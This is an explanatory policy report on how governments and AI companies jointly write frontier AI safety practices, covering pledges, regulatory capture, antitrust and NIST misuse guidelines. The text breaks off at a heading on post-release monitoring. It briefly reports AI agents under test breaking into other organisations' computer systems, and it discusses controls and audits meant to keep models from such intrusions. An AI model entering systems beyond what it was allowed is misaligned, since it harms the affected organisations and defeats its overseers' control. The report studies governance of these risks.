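# How governments and AI companies write safety practices together, for model developers and for deployers

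## What it means for governments and AI companies to write safety practices together

Co-development of AI safety practices is any process in which a public body and companies both shape the content of a practice, such as which tests to run on a model before release, what to tell customers about its limits, or when to report an accident. Governments began to work this way on the most capable AI systems in 2023, when the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from a group of developers. In 2024 sixteen companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul, and the European Union passed its AI Act, which puts binding duties on the suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models. By then, according to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), it was settled that governments would regulate "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or beyond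 the level of the best existing ones. It was not yet settled how they would do so, or how much of the detail the companies would supply.

### Developers and deployers

Such practices address two kinds of company, frontier model developers and application deployers. Suppose one company trains a large language model and sells access to it. That company is a frontier model developer if the model is among the most capable of its day. Another company, which makes software for medical clinics, buys that access and builds a booking assistant. Patients write to the assistant in ordinary sentences, and it finds a free slot and enters the appointment. This software supplier is an application deployer, meaning a company that uses a model, usually another company's, in a product or in its own operations. Under EU law, which divides the roles more finely, the supplier is a "downstream provider" and the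 "deployer" is the clinic, which uses the finished system in its work.

The developer controls the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. It also chooses the training data and can run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) on the model as a whole. These can test whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, or how often it gives way when a user tries to talk it out of its restrictions. But the developer knows almost nothing about the clinic. The supplier usually cannot alter the weights and never saw the training data, but it knows who the patients are, writes the assistant's standing instructions, and decides whether the assistant can open medical records or cancel an appointment without a receptionist's approval. Suppose a patient mentions chest pain while asking for an appointment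 next Thursday. Testing the model alone won't show whether the finished assistant books the appointment or tells the patient to call an ambulance, because that depends on instructions and tools that the supplier added.

Developers sell to all sectors, so the clinic is one of many customers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how a single model passes into many products, some of them possibly in settings where errors endanger people. Any flaw in the model's weights passes into those products too. Partnership on AI, a non-profit body, drew up its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* with companies, academics and civil society groups. The guidance accordingly asks model providers to evaluate the model and its interfaces, and leaves risk tests for specific uses to the downstream developer. It also recommends that the provider hand over documentation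 on intended uses, known limitations and ways to reduce risk. Without this, the supplier of the booking assistant would know too little about the model to test it properly. The model's developer also loses some control if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, because it can then no longer shut down the systems that others build on them.

### Why a regulator would ask the companies

Much of the case for involving companies is that they have the knowledge needed to write safety practices. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* notes that private firms do most frontier research and deployment, and that the technology moves faster than policy. Schuett and colleagues apply this argument to safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An official writing a detailed framework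 would need to know what current models can do and which safeguards work, and that information is largely proprietary. The official would also have to revise the framework more often than legislatures, regulators or standards bodies usually manage.

A model's score on an evaluation depends heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do with tools, better instructions or extra training. An evaluator who does this badly will report that the model lacks a dangerous capability it actually has. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues judged the methods to be more art than science. A statute that prescribed one year's procedure could have required companies to keep running a test that no longer revealed anything.

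Schuett and colleagues also argue that judging a practice is easier than specifying one. A regulator may be unable to say in advance what would make a new model safe enough, but still be able to find the flaw in a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is sufficiently safe). This is plausible, and examiners in many fields work this way, but Schuett and colleagues assert the claim more than they support it, and much depends on it. Because the company wrote the safety case and chose the evidence, a reader without independent access to the model can check whether the argument is coherent, but that doesn't establish that it is true.

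Almost no one in this literature concludes that companies should write the practices alone. Anderljung and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft writing in a personal capacity, called self-regulation an important but insufficient first step. They wanted a wider group to set the standards, developers to be required to tell regulators what they were doing, and some authority to have the power to punish developers that ignored the standards.

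### Principles first, rules later

If companies supply the detail, the government's own text can stay short. Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as one naming the protocol a developer must use to test for dangerous capabilities. With rules, companies know what they must do and regulators can check compliance cheaply. But rules become outdated quickly and encourage companies to satisfy only their letter. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example. Principles last longer and reward companies for finding better methods, but they cost more to enforce, give less legal certainty and can make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

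The choice arises separately for each requirement and at three levels, with the text growing more specific from legislation to agency regulation to voluntary standards. Even voluntary standards can have legal effect. In the EU, authorities presume that a company following a standard from an officially appointed body complies with the law behind it (a "presumption of conformity"), so whoever drafts the standard is writing something close to law. Schuett and colleagues therefore ask who has the expertise to specify a requirement, how often it will need revision, and whether the drafters' incentives match the public purpose. Where industry dominates a standards body, they would keep more of the drafting with the regulator.

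They tried the scheme on nine practices that the British government had listed before its 2023 AI safety summit, including evaluations, security for model weights and labels for AI-generated material. They concluded that most should stay fairly abstract for now. An exception was the categories of information that developers report about their models, which a rule could already specify. Overall, they advise legislators to require developers to follow high-level principles, regulators and independent third parties to monitor closely how developers do so, perhaps with officials stationed permanently in developers' offices, and governments to urgently build the expertise to assess what this monitoring finds. These three measures depend on one another. As practice matures, specific rules should replace more of the principles.

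The advice rests on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly;
- many safety practices are still young;
- developers are best placed to invent better ones;
- developers' incentives diverge from the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators can assess practices better than they can specify them;
- developers can bear legal uncertainty.

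Schuett and colleagues name three conditions that together might make rules the better choice: adequate safety measures exist and officials can specify them, people outside the developers, such as academics, can innovate on safety about as well as developers can, and legal certainty is a main aim of the policy. They did not think these conditions held in 2024. American nuclear regulation moved the other way, from detailed rules towards principles, from the 1990s onwards, but its regulators began with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology.

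Two of the assumptions support the argument less than they seem to. The authors admit that the divergence of incentives could be a reason to choose either principles or rules, since a company with the wrong incentives will interpret a principle in its own favour and will also game a rule. Oversight decides the matter. Without officials who can tell a good safety case from a bad one, a regime of principles becomes self-regulation, even if it is written into statute.

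The assumption about legal uncertainty fits a handful of developers with millions of customers, but not a firm that sells software to clinics. Such a firm has few lawyers and would often prefer a list of requirements, and it is easier to write down how a booking assistant can go wrong than how a frontier model can. So the conditions for rules may arrive much sooner for many deployers than for developers. Schuett and colleagues do not pursue this, though they confine their oversight-heavy regime to frontier developers and favour something less onerous for the vast majority of AI systems.

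### Regulatory capture

The usual objection to governments and AI companies writing safety practices together is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, every practice a company helped write is captured from the start, so the term can't be used to distinguish good arrangements from bad ones. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, requires both an outcome contrary to the public interest and industry influence that caused it. By this definition, a company that talks a regulator out of a useless test has influenced the regulator but not captured it. The narrower definition is more useful, although anyone who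 alleges capture must then say what the public interest was, and when Wei and colleagues asked experts for the proper goals of AI regulation, they got fourteen different answers.

AI has the features that make regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* lists rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and a high concentration of resources. The first two are also why governments consult companies at all, so a government cannot get the benefit of co-development without the risk of capture.

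Interviews with AI policy experts suggest what companies might want from helping to write safety practices. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, none of them with people then working at companies that develop general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, but a majority feared weak regulation or none. One described an outcome in which industry gets lawmakers to shift requirements from developers of general-purpose models to deployers. In the clinic example, the software supplier would then be responsible for faults in model weights that it can neither inspect nor repair.

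The more familiar worry, that large firms welcome strict rules because small rivals cannot afford them, came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it. One said that developers had no market position to protect because their products were not yet profitable, but this reason will no longer hold once they are. The other thought that when a training run costs a billion dollars, regulation hardly adds to the barrier to entry. That argument applies to would-be developers but much less to small deployers. A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company has its existing practices written into the rules, so that it spends nothing new while its competitors must catch up. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that large technology firms have often turned existing regulation to their advantage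 without seeking new barriers. It also observes that lawyers, media companies and many other established professions may try to influence a regulator too, because AI threatens their incomes.

Corporate lobbyists also outnumber those representing other groups. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. *Generative Influence*, a later report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, also finds that the vast majority represent corporate interests. Several of Wei's interviewees said that companies prefer to argue over technical detail, where they hold the data and groups without engineers drop out. Safety practices consist largely of technical detail, so co-development favours the companies in this respect even when nobody intends it.

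The best quantitative evidence comes from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society organisations contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, which counts against the idea that businesses swamp officials with technical material. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited legal and government sources far more often than individual firms did. The study left out most submissions from individuals, who sent about 8,300 of the roughly 10,500 it excluded as too short to carry much substance.

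Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a route to regulatory capture, but they also note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the press and congressional testimony. Commenting is also the weakest way to influence a text. A company that sits in the drafting group, or that writes its own safety framework under a one-page pledge, does not need to persuade anyone through a public docket.

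Critics see capture as far more advanced. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 mechanisms of capture and report 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They also say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models grew weaker with each draft. Their list is useful for knowing what to look for but, as they acknowledge, can't show how common capture is. They also record the narratives people use to justify capture. One of the most common is that regulation stifles innovation, which a person might argue in good faith.

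Three safeguards are common. A public body can publish its drafts so that outsiders notice when a requirement disappears between versions. It can include academics and civil society groups in the drafting, rather than only accepting their written comments. It can also have the power to impose rules if the talks fail, so that companies gain less by stalling.

Publication alone does the least to change the bargaining between governments and companies. Tran and colleagues report an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Seats in the drafting process help only groups that can afford to send people who understand the technical argument, which is why Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise outside industry. The power to impose rules changes the bargaining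 most, but a regulator that asks companies for help may be unable to write good rules without them. It can still keep smaller powers, such as one Schuett and colleagues mention, in which the regulator delegates the drafting of a standard but decides whether following it counts as compliance with the law.

### Five forms of co-development

Arrangements between governments and AI companies differ most in who drafts the safety practices and in what, if anything, binds the company afterwards. Five kinds of arrangement appear repeatedly.

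| Form | Who holds the pen | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Government and companies agree a short text; each company writes its own detailed policy | Its reputation |
| Guideline | A public body drafts; companies and others comment | Nothing directly, though customers, courts or other regulators may treat the text as a yardstick |
| Testing agreement | A public body and one developer settle the terms of access to a model | The terms of the agreement, while it lasts |
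| Code tied to a law | Drafters work with companies and other parties under a public body's supervision | The law; the code offers one way to meet it |
| Licensed private verifier | A private body, under a licence from the state, checks companies against a standard that it may help to write | A legal duty to undergo the check, or a legal benefit for passing it |

Each of these forms has a different weakness. Under a pledge, each company sets the standard it is judged by. Under a testing agreement, a public body does the testing, but the developer still decides what the testers may see and how long they have. A code tied to a law has real consequences, so companies have reason to fight over every line of it. If companies choose and pay their own private verifiers, lenient verifiers will attract more customers, and the system then depends on how readily the state withdraws a verifier's licence.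 *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* nonetheless prefers private governance to a single central regulator, partly because so many interests would put pressure on that regulator. California has passed laws on verification bodies and AI auditors. In practice, the forms also mix. A guideline becomes more like a requirement when a bank supervisor starts asking about it, and a pledge can become the first draft of a statute.

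Four questions make it possible to compare such different arrangements. Who wrote the practice, and who was absent? What are companies expected to do, and which companies: the one that trained the model or the one that built the booking assistant? What binds a company to the practice, and what happens if it stops complying? What evidence is there that the practice has had an effect? The last question is the hardest to answer, because publishing a safety framework does not show that it changed anything. Evidence of effect would be a release that the company delayed, a safeguard that it would not otherwise have built, or a harm that became rarer, and somebody outside the company has to be able to check for these.

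## Company pledges: from the Seoul commitments to the White House Accord

Pledges came first because a government can obtain them without passing a law or employing engineers. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to let outsiders do the same. They also agreed to share information about risks with one another and governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Finally, they promised to develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate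 change and cancer.

The text ran to three pages. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only generative models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so a signatory behind the frontier had promised little about its models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The next administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody rescinded the commitments.

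That autumn, before its summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies, and it published its own paper alongside their answers. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* listed the nine practices that Schuett and colleagues later sorted into principles and rules. Officials offered the practices as options for a few frontier companies and required none of them, but readers could now compare a company's policy with the government's list and see what was missing. The list also included a practice absent from the White House text, "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards.

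In May 2024 that idea became the core of the commitments sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would test for them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This pledge goes further than any other in this history, although each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them.

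Most published frameworks name a few capabilities that would cause alarm, usually help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. They commit the company to test for these at set points in development and to tighten its safeguards as a model improves. If tests showed that a model could substantially help a novice make a pathogen, for example, the company would keep the weights under stricter security and release the model only with filters on dangerous biological questions. Most frameworks also state when the company would pause, who inside it is responsible, and how it will revise the document. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, fewer than had signed at Seoul. For some of these companies the framework is no longer voluntary, because, as Tam reports in *United States*,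 a California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.

### Whether companies keep their pledges

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out, using the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four indicators, covering whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then looked for evidence on each of the sixteen signatories, using only material that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

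The companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 per cent. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45.

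The two-month difference in signing dates can hardly explain that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may partly show that a company had promised what it was already doing. The former congressional staffer described the same strategy to Wei and colleagues, but for rules rather than pledges.

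Protection of model weights scored worst, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven companies scoring zero. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds, as the same section reports.) Rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34 per cent, which is surprisingly low because companies normally want people to know about such rewards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government or that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments.

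These numbers measure disclosure more directly than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have broken its promise or kept it without publishing the evidence. Companies can also have good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, because a detailed account would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the others could probably disclose more without harm, since at least one company satisfied each of the indicators on weight security.

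Some scores are also too high. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92 per cent, largely because companies that make no such models passed by default. The average among the eight companies that do make them was 84 per cent. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment's text did not define success.

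The study also has no baseline, so it cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Some of its indicators reward ordinary commercial behaviour, such as publishing what a model can do, which all sixteen companies did. An earlier inquiry by *MIT Technology Review*, which Wang and colleagues summarise, reached similar conclusions. The magazine questioned the first seven signatories, six of which replied, and found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting. The agreement between the two inquiries is only moderately reassuring, because both depend on what companies chose to disclose.

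Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges include a specific goal, define the evidence that would show a company had reached it, and target particular companies or a particular layer of the industry. They also recommend that each signatory report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what it has done and whether it has changed anything because of the pledge.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

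The next large American pledge came on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House has since listed as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document has two pages, one of them for signatures. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledge, did not sign the accord.

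The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
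- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

They also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety.

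Much of this is new since 2023. The earlier commitments dealt mainly with what a company should do to a model before releasing it and what it should tell the public. The Accord deals with how a company supervises itself, and it also covers training, when a model may already act on computer systems before any customer has used it. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* compares the arrangement to those of banks, listed companies and manufacturers, where people other than the managers also judge whether the managers' controls work. The board committee matters for a similar reason. An engineer who finds a fault may have to persuade the executive whose product launch it would delay, while independent directors have less to lose from the delay.

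The external audit is limited because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer planned to review one in every thousand actions that its agents take during tests, an auditor could confirm that the reviews take place as planned, and the company would pass, even if a competent outsider thought the sample far too small. Judging the plan itself requires an outside standard. The Accord does not name the auditors or the tests they should apply, and the promise to develop standards together leaves that work to the companies. The companies also do not promise to publish the auditors' findings. The reports go to the board committee, so an outside researcher could repeat the exercise of Wang and colleagues and again find little to score.

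The companies have at least accepted deadlines. Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six on 3 December 2026, and CNA (2026) quotes the White House's account of the result. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, and the companies are to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

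These milestones meet part of what Wang and colleagues asked for. The December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor can be checked with a yes or no, unlike the 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams. But that deadline awkwardly falls a month before the one for minimum standards. The White House also calls these internal standards, which leaves open whether all six companies will share one set or each will write its own. Separate sets would make clean audits hard to compare across companies.

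### What binds a signatory

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Mondaq notes that it imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets up no government certification. The signatories wrote only that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure".

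A public promise can still have legal consequences if it misleads customers. The FTC enforces the general ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the agency's three-part test for deception: there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead; the consumer must be acting reasonably in the circumstances; and the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it bears on the consumer's decision.

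The test would catch some breaches of the Accord and miss others. The clearest case would be a company that told customers an independent auditor had examined its controls when none had. That is a false statement of fact, and a hospital or bank choosing between models could easily have relied on it. A company that missed the December deadline would be harder to pursue, because the FTC would have to show that a promise made at the White House amounted to a representation to consumers and that it affected what they bought. The promise of "robust" controls would be harder still to enforce, because almost any control fits the word. The wording does help the FTC in one respect, because the signatories describe their own companies as "committed to doing this" in the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which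 is more definite than a statement of what companies in general should do.

The FTC must also choose to bring the case. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the commission has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. A broken safety promise would fall under false claims. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force, the interagency body that Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Ferguson would be accusing a company of breaking an agreement that Trump had signed and praised. No FTC case over the Accord is known, and the first deadlines had not passed as of early December 2026.

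Legislation is the more dependable way to make a pledge binding. California's requirement to publish safety frameworks turned part of the Seoul commitments into law within two years. Tam adds that New York's law on frontier AI takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress whose provisions on risk management, board governance and independent evaluation resemble the Accord's. None of the federal proposals had become law by November 2026. A company that signs the Accord may therefore be preparing for duties it expects to face anyway, or hoping that the pledge will persuade Congress not to legislate.

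### Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

The promise to meet and set standards raises a legal problem because the signatories compete with one another. American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, but judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

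On 12 September 2026, two weeks before the Accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the development of frontier models until safety research could catch up. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that he also wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety measures without being accused of collusion. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports his remarks and those of FTC chairman Ferguson, who said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and accused the companies of "moat digging", or seeking protection from challengers.

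Other officials were milder but no more supportive of an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* adds that he was considering whether to update the government's antitrust guidance on cybersecurity to cover AI, and that as of mid-September no company had asked him for a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, argued that nobody needs an exemption for legitimate cooperation on safety because the law does not prohibit it. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

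Whether companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to do together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* begins with the easiest case, sharing technical information about threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could share information such as attack signatures and defences with little antitrust risk, as long as they did not share prices, output, costs or business plans. The same reasoning plausibly covers one developer telling another that a certain trick defeats a model's safeguards. Any company may slow down on its own, but an agreement between companies to delay new models is riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing statutory protections for joint research would cover it only in part.

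Officials who reply that no antitrust exemption is needed are therefore right about shared warnings, but for a joint slowdown their reply amounts to a refusal. The standards promised in the Accord fall between these two cases. A common method for keeping an agent inside its test environment looks like ordinary standards work, but a common rule that no model may be sold until an auditor approves it would affect release dates and would most burden a small rival that could not afford the auditor. Crowell & Moring notes that the promise to meet may raise antitrust concerns and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) also describes a new suit against leading developers that alleges such coordination.

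Antitrust specialists mostly side with the officials. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them whether competing firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities deserve special protection. The most common answer was that the firms need no exemption but would benefit from guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One panellist said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that an agency may excuse harm to competition because of a safety benefit, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The Court had rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. If that reading is right, a joint slowdown would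 be unlawful even if it made everyone safer, and only Congress could permit it.

Guidance also governs only how the two federal agencies use their discretion. A court may find it persuasive, but it does not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. Mondaq adds that an agency cannot create a new statutory exemption by interpretation. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower solution, an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal their technology. It would protect the least controversial cooperation but would not change the legal position of pacing agreements. The 2014 statement already makes sharing threat information fairly safe, so the bill's main benefit would probably be protection against private suits.

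### The absence of deployers

Companies that only deploy models in applications hardly appear in any of these pledges. The September 2023 group included firms such as Salesforce, Palantir and Adobe, better known for business software than for frontier models. But they signed a text that the White House had first agreed with developers, and Wang and colleagues observe that some of the commitments fit them poorly. A company that largely does not develop models has few weights to protect, yet it scores zero if it doesn't describe how it protects them. The text did not cover the instructions and permissions that such a company does control. The Seoul commitments, with their thresholds and frameworks, are also addressed to developers.

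The Accord is unclear about whether it covers companies that only deploy models. Crowell & Moring notes that it purports to represent companies "training and deploying frontier models", and that far more companies deploy such models than train them. It is not yet known whether deployers will adopt it. Read literally, "training and deploying" describes a company that does both, and the supplier of the clinic's booking assistant only deploys. The four layers would not suit such a supplier either. A firm with twenty employees may have no independent directors to form a committee, and it cannot monitor a model's training.

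Deployers face pressure from prosecutors instead. On 3 December 2026, the day of the meeting on the Accord, the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors will assess the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), which is based on the announcement because STL.News could not obtain the memorandum itself, lists three areas of emphasis: limits on what automated systems may do on their own authority, continuous monitoring and independent testing. The guidance creates no new offence, but prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges, which gives deployers a reason to adopt such practices that no pledge has given them. Tam similarly advises businesses that use frontier models to restrict the system's permissions, be able to switch off its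 autonomous functions, and review their contracts with developers for safety and reporting obligations. The contract matters because the Accord gives customers no right to see an audit, so a software supplier that wants to know what its developer's auditor found will have to negotiate for that information.

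## NIST's guidelines on misuse, monitoring and incidents

The companies that signed the Accord promised to develop safety standards together, but the United States already has a public body that writes standards with industry, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and publishes technical guidelines, which are voluntary because it has no regulatory power. One of its centres does much of its work on frontier models and tests models before release under agreements with their developers. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The administration, which now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026.

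NIST gets much of the information it needs from outsiders. It may begin with a request for information, such as CAISI's request on AI agents, which banks and others answered. It also holds workshops, invites comments on drafts and consults its AI Consortium, which has more than 290 member organisations (NIST, 2026). The Cyber AI Profile, a cybersecurity guide for organisations that adopt AI, followed the usual sequence. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, held a workshop in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments (NIST, 2026).

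### Guidelines on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) deals with people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. "Dual-use foundation models" are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public safety, so in practice they are mostly frontier models. The misuse includes making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and generating sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) released the text in January 2025 as a second draft, having revised the first after public comment, and asked for comments again.

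The guidelines set seven objectives for a developer:

1. identify potential misuse risk;
2. plan to manage that risk;
3. protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary;
4. measure the misuse risk of deploying the model;
5. mitigate the risk before deployment;
6. monitor and respond to misuse;
7. disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

NIST lists practices and recommendations under each objective and describes them as examples. A company may meet an objective in another way that it considers appropriate and proportionate to the risk. In Schuett and colleagues' terms, the objectives are principles and the practices are optional rules.

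The fourth objective in the guidelines is to measure the risk of misuse. A developer that fears its model could help a novice make a pathogen, for example, should test the model on tasks that such a person would face. NIST provides one appendix on the characteristics of measurement tasks and another on chemical and biological misuse. It warns that the results may prove little. Testers cannot safely imitate the whole project, and the developer may not employ anyone with the necessary knowledge, some of which governments guard closely. A model that does well on an easy-to-run set of questions may do badly in a more realistic test. Even with good advice from the model on one step, the novice would still need equipment, materials and a way to spread the pathogen. The developer should then document its work. NIST points outside evaluators in particular to the documentation for this objective and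 for identifying, mitigating and monitoring misuse.

The guidelines cover only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a textbook would serve a novice equally well, the model's marginal risk is small. This matters a great deal to developers that publish their weights, since critics often judge open models by everything they can do instead of by what they add. The words "if necessary" in the third objective were presumably written for the same developers, because weights that anyone can download don't need guarding. But publication makes the fourth and fifth objectives more important, because NIST warns that safeguards are often brittle, and a developer can't fix copies of a published model that other people hold.

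NIST addresses developers first, but it also describes what eight other groups can do, from cloud companies to the public. Platforms that host models for download, for example, can forbid misuse in their terms of service and report evidence of it. NIST says companies that build or deploy applications should start from the information the developer shares and focus on mitigation and monitoring.

This division of work is sensible for the supplier of the clinic's booking assistant. The supplier has no reason to test whether the underlying model can answer questions about pathogens. It can restrict the assistant to questions about appointments, and it can notice if somebody uses the clinic's website to get free access to the model. But it depends on the developer's disclosure, which is voluntary, like everything else in the guidelines.

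The January 2025 draft is the latest known version. It cited President Biden's executive order on AI as part of its authority, and President Trump revoked that order the same month. The order was not the draft's only legal basis, so the revocation alone did not prevent NIST from finishing it. But NIST was not obliged to finish it, and commenters could not force it to.

### Monitoring AI systems after release

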